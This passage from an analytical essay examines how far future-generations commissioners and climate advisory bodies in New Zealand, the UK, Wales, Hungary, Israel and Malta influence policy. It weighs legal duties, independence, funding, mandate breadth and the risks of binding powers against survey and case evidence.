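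The commissioner is an officer of Parliament, like the Auditor-General. The Governor-General appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of the House of Representatives, for a renewable five-year term. A committee of members chaired by the Speaker considers the office's budget, so the ministries the commissioner criticises do not control it. The commissioner can choose what to investigate, obtain information from public authorities and report to the House, but cannot reverse a decision.

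This arrangement probably helps to explain why the office has lasted. New Zealand has elected its parliament by proportional representation since 1996, and most governments since then have needed support from other parties. That may also have helped the office last, though it had already survived its first decade under single-party majorities. The choice of commissioners may be another reason. Simon Upton, who took over in 2017, had been an environment minister for the centre-right National Party, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an activist.

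The office's influence is clearest on climate law. In July 2017 Upton's predecessor, Jan Wright, recommended that New Zealand adopt a law like the UK's Climate Change Act, with a series of emissions budgets and an independent commission to advise on them. Upton advised on the law's design in 2018. In November 2019 parliament passed the Zero Carbon amendment to the country's climate law, with National's support, creating both the budgets and the commission.

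The law closely matches Wright's recommendation, but she was not the only person calling for one. Generation Zero, a youth campaign group, had published its own proposal for a Zero Carbon Act a few months before her report, and Labour and the Greens supported the idea before they entered government that October. The law would probably have passed without her. Her report may have made the law easier for National to support, since an officer of Parliament had recommended the model while National was still in power.

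Upton had less success with a proposal that would have cost somebody money. In 2019 he argued that companies should not be able to offset carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by planting trees, because the trees may burn or die while the warming from the emissions continues, but the government kept forestry offsets. The law that followed Wright's advice set a target of cutting methane from farming and waste by 24–47% by 2050, but in October 2025 a National-led government announced that it would lower this to 14–24%.

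### How the Climate Change Committee's advice becomes law

The UK committee that New Zealand copied is not a future-generations office either, but it has to defend a target whose deadline is decades away. *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2018) describes a small body of technical experts with about 30 staff and an average budget of £3.7 million, more than twice the Welsh commissioner's. Ministers appoint its members and provide most of its money. Averchenkova et al. consider this reliance on the government a clear shortcoming, though they found no evidence that it had done harm.

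The Climate Change Act 2008 links the committee's advice to legal obligations as follows.

1. The committee recommends a carbon budget, which is a limit on the UK's emissions over five years. It does so about 12 years before the period begins.
2. The government proposes a level and Parliament votes on it. Once passed, the budget binds the government.
3. The government publishes the policies it will use to meet the budget.
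4. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress and recommends further policies. The government has a duty to respond, but can refuse.
5. If the government does not meet its obligations under the Act, anyone with standing can ask a court to review what it has done.

The committee has only an advisory power throughout. Parliament makes the binding decision, and a judge enforces it.

The Climate Change Committee has an excellent record on the budgets themselves. Parliament adopted its headline figures for the 2050 target and for each of the first five budgets, although the Treasury opposed the fourth. Ministers rejected some of the technical advice, ignoring a recommendation to tighten the second and third budgets and leaving international shipping out of the fifth. The committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) reports that the government has now laid legislation to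 count international shipping and aviation from the sixth budget onwards, about a decade after the committee's advice on the fifth. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) reports that the government accepted the committee's headline proposals for the seventh budget, a cut of about 87%, and that Parliament has since passed it.

Ministers find it easier to accept a distant target than a policy. The seventh carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042, when few of the ministers who agreed to it will still be in office. Removing a levy from electricity bills or restricting gas boilers has a cost now, and today's ministers get the blame. So the committee's success with targets comes partly from the short-term thinking that future-generations offices are supposed to correct.

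The budgets seem to influence the government's plans. The committee's 2026 report compares the government's current climate plan with two later carbon budgets and with the UK's 2030 Paris Agreement pledge, which British law does not enforce.

| Target | Binding in UK law? | Cut from 1990 level | Does the plan reach it on paper? | Share of the necessary cuts with credible plans or only some risks |
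|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Carbon Budget, 2028–2032 | Yes | 57% | Yes | 100% |
| Paris pledge, 2030 | No | 68% | No, it reaches 65% | 59% |
| Sixth Carbon Budget, 2033–2037 | Yes | 76%, including international aviation and shipping | Yes | 62% |

The fifth budget is the easiest of the three targets, because Parliament set it before the UK adopted its net zero target. The sixth requires a deeper cut than the Paris pledge, yet the government planned enough cuts to meet the sixth budget and not enough to meet the pledge. Officials appear to have aimed at the targets that a court can enforce. But the legal duty has not made the plan for the sixth budget much more believable, since over a third of the cuts face significant risks or lack sufficient plans. The sixth budget's later deadline also makes it easier to fill a gap on paper, for instance by assuming a rapid increase in machines that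 remove carbon dioxide from the air.

In 2018 Averchenkova and colleagues warned that ministers risked being taken to court if they did not follow the committee's policy advice more carefully. Campaign groups later won two cases. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's net zero strategy did not meet the Act's requirements, and ruled against its replacement in 2024. The current plan, published in October 2025, is the third attempt. The judges could require a better plan but could not choose its policies. Without the binding budgets, the campaigners would have had very little legal basis to sue.

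### Who uses the committee's work in Parliament?

Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan also tried to measure the committee's influence on debate. They searched Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, for mentions of the committee or its adaptation subcommittee between December 2008 and May 2018. They found 856 in 379 sittings, with 484 in the Commons and 372 in the Lords. They then read the six debates in which the two houses approved the first five carbon budgets to see how speakers used the committee's work.

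Mentions of the committee rose from around 55 in 2010 to well over 100 in both 2015 and 2016, then fell in 2017. Members of Parliament may have been talking about climate change more, but mentions of the committee also rose relative to mentions of "climate change", from about 7% in 2010 to 13% in 2017.

Labour, which was in opposition for most of the period, made about 60% of the mentions of the committee in the Commons. Conservatives made just under a quarter, and no prime minister mentioned it. In the carbon budget debates, every speaker who cited the committee while calling for specific action wanted the government to do more. About two-thirds of the references that took a position on the government were critical.

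*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the study, concludes that the committee works mainly as a "knowledge broker", supplying information that politicians trust. It finds little evidence that the committee merely justified what the government had already decided. The pattern of mentions supports this second finding, since a government seeking to justify its decisions would have cited the committee more often than its opponents did.

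Mentions measure only attention, though, so the study is weaker evidence that the committee changed policy. The committee's chair at the time, Lord Deben, sat in the House of Lords and made 5.8% of the mentions. The 2018 report discloses that Fankhauser is a former member of the committee. It also credits the committee with an important part in the 2013 reform of the electricity market, but the Hansard count can't show what would have happened to the reform without the committee.

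### How much of the committee's advice do governments follow?

*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) has the best long-run figures. The committee made 700 recommendations in its annual progress reports between 2009 and 2020, and the government answered 592 of them. The researchers read each answer and classed it as an acceptance, a rejection or a non-committal reply.

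The study found that the government accepted 23% of the recommendations overall. According to CAST's summary of the study, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), the government rejected 47% of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and was non-committal about 31%. It rejected 49% of the 108 on adapting to climate change and was non-committal about 24%.

A duty to respond guaranteed the committee an answer, but its recommendations were very rarely accepted in full. The exact number is unclear. According to the summary, 2% of the accepted recommendations were accepted in full, which would be about three. One sentence in the study's abstract could also mean 2% of all those answered, or about 12.

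The government accepted some kinds of recommendation more often than others. On emissions, it was over four times more likely to accept advice that covered several sectors than advice about one sector, and less likely to accept advice containing a numerical target or a deadline. On adaptation, it was nearly five times more likely to accept repeated recommendations than new ones. CAST advises other committees to be persistent, which seems sensible, but the statistics can't separate the effect of repetition from the passage of time. A recommendation may succeed at the third attempt because a flood or a new minister has changed the politics. If advisers dropped targets and deadlines to win more acceptances, it would be harder to tell whether the government had done what it agreed to do.

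The Climate Change Committee's 2026 grades measure what a government has done rather than what it wrote in reply. The UK government's *Progress in reducing emissions*, its response to the committee's 2025 report, covers all 43 recommendations the committee made to it that year. A year later, the committee saw good progress on eight, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17, and none on four. It thought it was too early to judge the remaining one. The committee also grades the devolved governments.

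| Government | Good or moderate progress | Insufficient or no progress | Too early to judge | Share with good or moderate progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | 12 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Scotland (January 2026) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 21 | 1 | 49% |
| Northern Ireland | 4 | 14 | 0 | 22% |

All four governments had the same adviser, with the same staff and reputation, so differences in the adviser can't explain why uptake ranged from 22% to 75%. The recommendations differed, and some may have been harder to carry out, but the most likely explanation is that the governments differ in how willing or able they are to act. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan had already noted in 2018 that Northern Ireland engaged with the committee less than Scotland and Wales did. An office's uptake rate may therefore reflect the government it advises as much as the office itself.

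The committee assigns the grades itself, and it counts late or partial action as progress. It wanted rules to stop new homes being connected to the gas grid from 2026. New rules for England and Wales start in March 2027 with a 12-month transition, so developers can keep installing gas boilers for a while. The committee called this moderate progress, though ministers may have planned the rules even without its advice. It also asked for a comprehensive programme to replace fossil-fuel heating in public buildings. The government is instead ending the scheme that paid for some of this work, and the committee graded this "no progress".

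The fall in UK emissions to half their 1990 level is even weaker evidence of the committee's influence. The decline began well before 2008, and almost half of the reduction since then has come from electricity supply, where coal plants closed and wind power grew for many reasons.

### Malta's Guardian and the Sustainable Development Commission

Watchdogs with long records are easier to study, partly because they survived. Two weaker bodies help to correct for this.

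Malta proposed an international guardian for future generations in the run-up to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Its Sustainable Development Act of 2012 created a national one, the Guardian of Future Generations, which can advise and advocate but relies on support from the ministry responsible for sustainable development. This is close to the weakest arrangement possible, because that ministry is also one of the bodies the Guardian ought to criticise. The Guardian still exists but lacks the means to do much, and it is hard to name a Maltese law or project that changed because of it.

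Tony Blair's government set up the UK's Sustainable Development Commission in 2000 to advise ministers, and later asked it to monitor how well departments were following the government's sustainability strategy. Jonathon Porritt, a well-known environmentalist, chaired it for most of its life. It had several dozen staff and cost a few million pounds a year, so it was not obviously worse funded than the Climate Change Committee.

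However, the commission had no basis in an act of Parliament. In July 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would stop funding the commission, which closed in March 2011. Ministers were cutting public bodies to save money and argued that sustainable development should become part of every department's ordinary work, overseen by ministers and a parliamentary committee. A member of the Knesset gave a similar reason that year for repealing the law on Israel's commission.

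The same government kept the Climate Change Committee, with a smaller budget. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan report that it spent £4.36 million in 2010/11 and £3.78 million the following year, though 2010/11 had been unusually busy because the committee was preparing advice on a carbon budget. The two bodies worked in overlapping fields, dealt with the same ministers and had no power to issue orders. But the government could close the commission by withdrawing its money, while closing the committee would have required Parliament to amend the act that set out its duties. The committee also had a narrower job, which the government needed done because the next carbon budget was due.

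Statutory protection lasts only while a majority wants to keep the statute. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party returned to power.

In 2011, Peter Davies, the Sustainable Development Commission's Welsh commissioner, became the Welsh Government's own Commissioner for Sustainable Futures. He held that post without statutory powers while ministers prepared the 2015 Act, which replaced the post with the present Future Generations Commissioner.

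## Which features of an office go with more influence?

Advice seems to have the most influence when the body receiving it already has a specific legal duty on the subject and has not yet made a public commitment. Much of the evidence for both conditions comes from court rulings and changed plans. Requiring a body to respond usually gets an answer, but there is little sign that this alone leads to changes. The evidence on funding, staff and cross-party support is mostly about whether an office survives, and there is at least one exception for each.

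### What the comparative studies compared

None of the main comparative studies of these offices measures influence directly. Rose compared what the offices are formally allowed to do. His survey covers 25 bodies. He searched for them in the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, classed as free in 2022, using material in English, French and German. He scored each body out of 21, based on its tools, the stages of policymaking and branches of government it could reach, and the strength of its legal basis. He left out money and staff because he had no comparable data, and independence because it was unclear in advance whether more of it would help.

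Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, then looked more closely at eight offices led by independent experts, counting Hungary's two versions separately. Four of the eight had closed, including the original Hungarian ombudsman, which scored 19, the Israeli commissioner (15) and France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations (6). Among those still open, Hungary's present deputy scored 13 and the Welsh commissioner 12. Rose concludes that an office lasts best with moderate powers and some mutual dependence with politicians. But Malta's Guardian has the same low score as the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, and only the commission closed. With eight cases, one different outcome could change the pattern.

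In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024, first published in 2018), Jones, O’Brien and Ryan compared institutions in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales. They judged success by influence on decisions, public discussion and longevity, but admitted that influence on decisions was a vague criterion. They warned that such bodies tend to face a threat to their existence within about one electoral cycle, especially if they get too much power too early.

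The closures in Israel and Hungary fit that timing. The explanation is less well supported, because the study overstates the powers of three of its six institutions. It describes Israel's commissioner as having an effective veto, which the law did not contain, and Welsh public bodies as obliged to follow recommendations that they can decline. It also describes Hungary's ombudsman as bringing many legal cases, but Krajnyák's later study found that he seldom used his powers against polluters.

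Von Knebel's 2023 comparison, as Kopča summarises it, rated nine institutions from 0 to 5 on power, time horizon, range, longevity, public reception, impartiality and feasibility. It included closed institutions so that the results would not be biased towards those that survived. Wales had the highest average, 4.1. Israel's commission averaged 1.5 and New Zealand's Commission for the Future averaged 1.2. The New Zealand commission existed from 1977 to 1982 and was separate from the environment commissioner. These scores can't explain why the two commissions failed, since closing early lowers the longevity score. Von Knebel also acknowledged that the method could not identify specific changes an institution had achieved.

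Averchenkova and colleagues combined a literature review with seven anonymous interviews, held in March and April 2026, with practitioners, researchers and advocates. They conclude that an office's performance depends on its mandate, political access, resources and context. Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker about problems, but it does not make the successes they described easier to check. The chapter credits the Welsh commissioner with a key role in stopping the M4 relief road and reports that the First Minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental. This does not match the reasons in his decision letter.

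The studies also overlap. Rose, Jones and von Knebel all include Israel and Wales in their samples. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) covers Israel, Hungary and Wales again, with fact sheets by Rose. Their agreement that strong offices get closed is therefore based mostly on the same two closures.

### Legal duties on the bodies being watched

A ministry has more reason to heed a commissioner who can point to a law it is about to break than one who can only offer the opinion that it should think about 2060. The ministry's lawyers then have to consider the risk of a lawsuit, even if someone other than the commissioner would have to bring it.

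The UK's carbon budgets are the best example of legal duties going with more influence. On paper, the government planned enough emissions cuts to meet a legally binding budget but not its unenforceable Paris pledge, and campaigners twice defeated its climate plans in court. Hungary's deputy commissioner has fewer powers than his predecessor had, but a constitutional duty to preserve natural resources helped him get looser forest protections annulled.

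Wales is an awkward case because its 56 public bodies all have duties towards future generations, yet the Auditor General found that some had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. This is probably because it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a Welsh body has complied. A judge can check a climate plan against a numerical target, but Welsh bodies write their own objectives, and ministers have treated the Act's seven goals as things to balance against one another.

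If a commitment is voluntary, an office may be able to do little more than remind people of it. Takle concluded roughly this after comparing Germany, which has three institutions supporting the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, with Norway, which has none. Germany was more open about how it carried out the goals, so the reminders may have had some value, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

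The evidence that a clear legal duty matters is some of the best for any feature, because it consists of court judgments and government plans. But it is better evidence about the law than about the office, because a clear duty helps everyone who cites it, including campaigners who would have gone to court even if there had been no commissioner.

### Getting in before the decision

A policy is easier to change in draft than after it has been announced. An official can delete a paragraph from a draft in an afternoon, but a minister who reverses a public decision has to admit a mistake or explain the change some other way.

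Fewer than half of the 25 bodies in Rose's survey had access to the drafting of policy or to its evaluation, and only Israel's commissioner had a formal role when parliament adopted it. All 25 could try to put an issue on the agenda, and most could comment on how governments carried policies out. A typical office can therefore warn about a housing shortage and later criticise the housing programme, but it may not be involved when officials choose between versions of that programme.

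Fülöp's local cases in Hungary fit the theory that an office has more influence before a decision is made. Councils changed draft plans, but one council did not change a development it had already approved. EU institutions also accept the European Ombudsman's early settlement proposals more often than her later formal recommendations, though the disputes that reach the later stage are harder, which may explain some of the difference.

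Rose and Hoffmann credit Shoham with speeding up an Israeli law on integrating disabled children into ordinary schools by informally threatening government representatives with a delay. They also state that 93 of the commission's 166 legislative initiatives succeeded. This is probably the same garbled statistic that Kopča repeated, because Shoham reported handling 93 bills and 73 recommendations, which add up to 166.

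Intervening early did not always work. For example, Fülöp's campaign for a greener 2010 budget failed. An office could still succeed after parliament had passed a law, as in the forest case, but that required a court ruling.

The evidence for early influence is moderate. Councils did change their plans, but Fülöp's office chose which cases to publicise. Early influence also leaves the fewest records, so published cases may understate it. It may also make an office more likely to be closed. In Rose's smaller study, two of the three expert-led offices with access to policy drafting have closed.

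### A duty to respond needs a reader

Rejecting a commissioner's advice is harder for a council when others scrutinise its published reasons. If nobody reads them, refusing takes only the afternoon an official might spend writing them. If a parliamentary committee summons the chief executive to defend them, or a local newspaper prints the weakest sentence, the council has to answer for its decision in public. Other councils may notice too.

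The duty to reply is not enough by itself to get recommendations accepted. The Climate Change Committee's acceptance rate was 23%. Rose and Hoffmann report that in Hungary, recipients of Fülöp's recommendations had 30 days to reply, and some simply replied that they disagreed.

Parliament can read an office's reports closely when others don't, though this doesn't guarantee a result. Opposition members in the UK regularly quoted the Climate Change Committee against the government. In Wales, a Senedd committee found a weakness in ministers' replies on prevention, but the government had not changed its position by the time the committee reported. In Israel, the law required the Knesset to debate the commissioner's annual report, according to Rose and Hoffmann, but only the chair of the responsible subcommittee attended when the commissioner presented it in 2004.

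Media coverage can also add to an office's influence. Fülöp's office featured in 353 press articles and 258 radio and television broadcasts in its first 18 months, an average of more than one item a day, and he used the publicity to give his recommendations more weight. Shoham also passed information he had obtained to the media and civil society groups, but the attention made him enemies in the Knesset.

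Belgium and Luxembourg would make a good test of whether a duty to respond changes government decisions. Rose describes their sustainability councils as similar in membership rules and in their concept of sustainable development, but only Belgium's government has to justify departing from the advice. The Belgian council issued 15 recommendations in 2022. A researcher could match those to similar ones in Luxembourg and see what each government did next. If uptake were about the same, the duty would look more like a formality. Rose does not compare uptake, so for now the evidence that a duty to respond changes decisions is weak, although there is good evidence that it produces replies.

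### Who appoints and pays

An office that depends on a minister for next year's budget has a reason to soften its criticism. Two cases fit the theory that this dependence weakens an office. New Zealand's environment commissioner, whose appointment and budget go through parliament, has lasted since 1987. The UK government closed the Sustainable Development Commission by withdrawing its funding.

Independence from ministers has not always gone with more influence. Ministers appoint the UK's Climate Change Committee and provide most of its funding, yet Parliament has adopted the headline carbon budgets it recommended. Sophie Howe, the Welsh commissioner, opposed the M4 relief road while the government promoting it was funding her office. Parliament, not ministers, funded Israel's commission, but the Speaker let it lapse after one term.

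Malta's Guardian depended almost completely on the government, but its members still gained some leverage by resigning publicly over its tight budget. Rose reports that the government then provided more money and staff.

Rose suggests that offices survive when they balance independence with dependence. This is hard to test, because almost any public office depends on politicians for something. Malta's Guardian has also survived, though Rose describes it as highly dependent on the government, which makes it seem more like the two weak offices that closed.

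Being close to those in power can help an office get their attention. Jones and colleagues point to Finland's Committee for the Future, whose 17 members are all parliamentarians, and to Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which sits inside the Prime Minister's Office. Both probably get invitations that an outside critic wouldn't. But Singapore has had the same ruling party for more than half a century, so its centre has never had to win over a new government.

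The evidence that independence increases influence is weak. It is mainly about whether offices survived and what officials thought might go wrong. The Senedd committee, for example, worried about how candid the Welsh commissioner was but did not identify any advice he had softened.

### How much do staff and money matter?

Influence did not rise steadily with staff numbers. The Sustainable Development Commission had the most staff, 60 according to Rose, but was not the strongest of these offices. Israel's commission had up to four staff and about 2 million shekels (€400,000) a year. Shoham reported that it worked on 273 issues in five years, or about 14 a year for each member of staff, and his work annoyed parliament enough that it abolished his post.

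An office's influence probably depends more on its workload than on its number of staff. Israel's commission dealt mostly with one parliament, which sent it the bills. Rose and Hoffmann count 27 staff in the Welsh office, including those who answer the phone and write the statutory report. They fill the equivalent of 23 full-time posts, less than half a post for each of the office's 56 public bodies. Fülöp had 35 staff and still built up a large backlog.

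A shortage of money clearly stops some work, such as the Welsh commissioner's section 20 reviews. It's less clear that extra money would change more decisions. The figures here can't show whether it would, because each office had different powers and a different government to persuade. Malta might offer better evidence, since the same Guardian worked there before and after the budget rose.

### A broad mandate or a narrow one?

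People who have studied or run these offices tend to favour a broad mandate. Kopča, who drew on documents and interviewed one senior figure from each of the Welsh and Israeli offices, recommends a broad scope with clear priorities. Averchenkova and colleagues prefer a mandate that is clear but flexible. A broad mandate makes sense because a decision about roads can affect health, public debt and nature, and an office with a narrow mandate might have to ignore two of those.

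The outcomes slightly favour narrower mandates. The Climate Change Committee has one subject and gives ministers a number they need. In Hungary, parties compromised by narrowing the proposed mandate from justice between generations to the environment, which helped win a large majority for an office with strong powers. Fülöp then interpreted "environment" broadly, and his work included World Heritage sites and the state budget. Shoham's mandate covered twelve fields, which gave more people a reason to complain that he was interfering.

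Finland is the main exception. Its Committee for the Future has had a wide remit since 1993, and Jones and colleagues report that the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses to official reports on the future. But the committee's members are elected politicians, so critics can't dismiss it as an outsider commenting on every issue.

The evidence is weak either way on whether offices with broad or narrow remits have more influence, and the comparative studies can't settle it because they mostly left out narrow bodies. Rose excluded institutions confined to one policy area, and von Knebel excluded those concerned only with environmental sustainability.

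### Support from more than one party

An office that only one party supports is easy to close when that party loses power. If several parties support it, a new government risks more by closing it, and the opposition is also more likely to quote its reports.

A change of government is a dangerous time for an office, but most of the surviving offices have got through at least one. The four closed offices in Rose's study lasted an average of 5.5 years, and all ended close to a change of government. But in a country that votes every four years, half of all dates fall within a year of an election, so some closures would come near one by chance. Among the surviving offices, Canada's environment commissioner outlasted changes of government in 2006 and 2015, and the Welsh office has so far outlasted the one in 2026.

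Broad support at the founding doesn't protect an office much. Hungary's parliament created its ombudsman almost unanimously, but a new majority removed his independence about four years later. Israel's commission also began with broad support, and in both countries keeping the office was harder than creating it. Both countries created their offices during periods of below-average growth and above-average unemployment. Rose's cases therefore suggest that the philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Klint Jensen are too pessimistic in arguing that short-sighted democracies would be unlikely to create strong offices like these.

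Continuing support should matter more, but researchers usually notice its loss only after an office closes, when the closure itself is the main evidence. General public approval is a poor substitute. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries in which support for such institutions exceeded 75%, but it is much easier to agree with a survey question than to change one's vote because a commission was abolished.

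### The features side by side

The strength ratings in the table are judgments about influence, and do not cover survival except where stated.

| Feature | A case that fits | A case that does not | Strength of evidence | What the evidence mainly consists of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific legal duties on the bodies being watched | UK carbon budgets | Wales: broad duties, uneven effect | Moderate | Court rulings and government plans |
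| Early entry into a decision | Draft local plans in Hungary | Fülöp's campaign on the 2010 budget | Moderate | Changed plans, many chosen by the office itself |
| Duty to respond | Miskolc, which revised its draft smog rules | UK government, which accepted 23% of the climate advice it answered | Strong for replies, weak for changes | Published replies |
| Independent appointment and funding | New Zealand's environment commissioner | Climate Change Committee, which ministers appoint and fund | Weak | Survival and officials' opinions |
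| Staff and money | Wales, which struggles to pay for reviews | Israel, busy with four staff | Weak above a basic minimum | Workloads and commissioners' testimony |
| Narrow mandate | Climate Change Committee | Finland's Committee for the Future | Weak | A few cases; practitioners often prefer breadth |
| Cross-party support | Finland's Committee for the Future | Hungary's first ombudsman | Weak for influence, moderate for survival | Dates of closures |

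Practitioners also stress qualities that are hard to tabulate, such as communicating clearly and working well with public bodies, both of which are among Kopča's best practices. They ran these offices and saw what happened in meetings, so their advice may well be right. But nearly every office claims to collaborate, and nobody has recorded how well each one does it.

The most successful cases usually combine several features, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Climate Change Committee's advice on carbon budgets comes early, concerns something the law requires, and is read in parliament and by campaigners. The committee has far less influence when it recommends policies that no law requires, even though its staff are much the same and the government must still respond. Carbon budgets are also distant targets, which ministers find easier to accept, so the law cannot explain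 all of the difference. But this comparison is better than most comparisons between countries, because the adviser and the government are the same.

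## Would binding powers make these offices more effective?

Binding powers would probably make these offices more effective, but mainly if the powers are narrow and a court or parliament still makes the final decision. The most promising option is to let a commissioner take a public body to court when it fails to act on a formal review. Powerful offices don't clearly close more often than weak ones, though critics warn that parliaments will abolish stronger offices. Limiting an office to advice doesn't guarantee that a parliament will accept it, since Scotland's parliament recently refused to create even an advisory commissioner.

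### Do strong powers get an office abolished?

The argument that they do has four premises.

1. An office with strong powers can obstruct politicians, who come to see it as a rival.
2. Politicians want to close an office that they see as a rival.
3. They can close it, by changing the law or leaving the post empty.
4. They would have left a weaker office alone.

If all four are true, giving an office binding powers can reduce its influence, because a commissioner with a veto who lasts five years may achieve less than an adviser who lasts fifty.

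The third premise is the safest, since politicians did this in both Israel and Hungary. The first two fit Israel less well than people often assume. Members of the Knesset did resent the commissioner, but mostly for his publicity and prestige, and the law gave him no power to delay a bill. In Hungary, the merger also included the other specialised ombudsmen, so it was not clearly a reaction to Fülöp's powers.

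The fourth premise has the weakest support. Nine of the 25 bodies in Rose's survey have closed, including the two with the most formal capacity to influence decisions and the four with the least. Rose suggests that a very weak body may close because its members protest, as they did in France, or because politicians decide it is superfluous.

His data also allow a rough test of whether "hard" powers are dangerous, though the result depends on how one classes Israel's commissioner. The four bodies that appear to fit his definition are Hungary's first ombudsman, Israel's commissioner, the Welsh commissioner and Belgium's sustainability council.

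| Classification of Israel's commissioner | Closed, among bodies with hard power | Closed, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hard power, as Rose has it | 2 of 4 (50%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| No hard power, as the law suggests | 1 of 3 (33%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Reclassifying one office removes the difference, so these numbers can't support a general rule in either direction.

Other explanations fit the closures at least as well. Five of the nine came in 2010 or 2011, when many governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis. Membership may matter too. Eight of the ten councils made up of employers, unions, campaign groups and similar interests still exist, compared with four of the nine bodies led by independent experts. Rose thinks the councils' roots in different parts of society may help keep them stable. But most of the councils are fairly weak, so the survey doesn't show whether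 they last because of those roots or because they pose little threat.

Courts and central banks have much stronger powers than any future-generations office, and many have kept them for decades. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997 under Labour, Conservative and coalition governments. Politicians tolerate this partly because the bank has a narrow, measurable target, and because investors may sell the country's debt if ministers interfere. Courts apply existing laws to cases that others bring. A commissioner who could veto anything harmful to people in 2100 would have a much vaguer job, and closing the office would cause no immediate financial loss.

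The Welsh Language Commissioner is a closer comparison. The Welsh Government proposed abolishing that post in 2017, then dropped the plan in 2019. The commissioner's power to impose legal standards may have made the post less popular with public bodies, but the post survived, perhaps because Welsh speakers, unlike future generations, can campaign for it.

The evidence fits the narrower claim that an office is at risk when it annoys politicians and lacks allies who can defend it. Both strong powers and press conferences can cause that annoyance.

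### Who gave the commissioner the right to decide?

The democratic objection would remain even if a powerful office were certain to survive. A commissioner with a veto could overrule elected politicians on behalf of future people, who had no say in the commissioner's appointment and can't correct any mistakes. Future people will also disagree with each other, so an official who claims to speak for all of them is choosing which of them to side with. In 2080, some residents of Newport may wish the government had built the M4 relief road, while others are glad to have the wetland.

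In *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, Beckman and Uggla (2017) reply that an ombudsman largely avoids this problem because it cannot sanction or compel. They argue that such an office would be more acceptable to parliaments and more consistent with various ideas of democratic legitimacy, and that ombudsmen in other fields have sometimes made a political difference without such powers. This is a good defence of an advisory office, but it doesn't apply to an office with a veto.

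The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that relations between present and future people cannot be democratically legitimate, because future people cannot authorise today's decisions. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, responds that some claims to represent people can be legitimate without authorisation. Earlier, Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, disputed that democratic legitimacy inevitably requires including future generations in decisions. These arguments make it easier to defend a commissioner who speaks for the unborn, but they don't justify letting one overrule parliament. If a parliament's decisions can be legitimate without future people's involvement, the case for a commissioner has to rest on making those decisions fairer or better informed.

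A binding power could also be limited to preventing irreversible damage to things nearly everyone in 2080 will want, such as drinkable water and a government that can pay its debts. People will still disagree about roads and taxes, but the commissioner wouldn't have to guess their opinions. This would be a better basis for a binding power than a general mandate, but it would cover few of the disputes these offices deal with, which are usually between reasonable interests.

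Tremmel's *Four Branches Model of Government* (2021) would let a future-generations institution propose laws but not delay or prevent them. Parliament would have to consider each proposal but could vote it down.

The political scientist Graham Smith thinks the answer is to involve the public. His *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015), published by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, argues that an office's legitimacy and survival may depend on promoting public participation. Smith later developed the case for citizens' assemblies. These typically bring together 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence and debate it over several weekends before making recommendations.

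An assembly could help an office because its members don't face re-election, so they have less reason to favour quick results. They also hold more varied opinions than a single commissioner, which is useful because future people will disagree with each other too. And when a commissioner presents the assembly's conclusions, it is harder for an opponent to dismiss them as one official's opinion, which was Levin's complaint in Israel.

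Green House's *Guardians of the Future* proposes a new legislative body selected by lottery, like a jury. Voters would not have chosen its members, so they would have a weak mandate for overruling parliament. The members would also be alive today, and future people would not have chosen them either. For an office as small as the Welsh one, cost is the more immediate problem, because a good assembly could use up a large part of the office's annual budget.

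### What does the public think?

Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, asked people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States how strongly they supported or opposed ten proposals. The polling company Kantar collected 1,000 complete responses from its online panels in each country. Respondents read a short description of each proposal. They read that the ombudsman could investigate complaints and propose laws, but could not force the government to change its actions.

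| Proposal | Would it bind anyone? | Popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert council on the future | No | First in five countries, fourth in the United States |
| Letting people sue the government on behalf of future generations | Yes, a court could require a change | Second or third in four countries, lower in the United States and especially Sweden |
| Making parliament debate the effects on future generations before passing a law | Yes, but only on procedure | One of the more popular overall |
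| Ombudsman without power to compel | No | Neither among the most popular nor the least |
| Voting at 15 | Not applicable | In the bottom two everywhere |

People do not seem to object to binding rules as such, since the right to sue did well in most countries. Fairbrother suggests that people with less trustworthy governments may see courts as a check on politicians. But he did not compare support for the same ombudsman with and without a veto, and the right to sue would belong to members of the public instead of an official. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of public support for access to the courts than for a powerful commissioner.

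The respondents were paid volunteers, and the Indian and Nigerian samples included too many young, urban and well-educated people to represent those countries. They were also reacting to ideas that many had never heard of. Fairbrother showed a randomly chosen group of them a warning that representing future generations would probably mean paying more now. The warning had no detectable effect on support, though he accepts that it may have been too weak.

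Support was higher among people who trusted existing institutions. A clear left–right divide appeared only in Sweden, where the left was more supportive, and in the United States, where the right was. The lack of a clear divide elsewhere is encouraging for an office that needs support from several parties.

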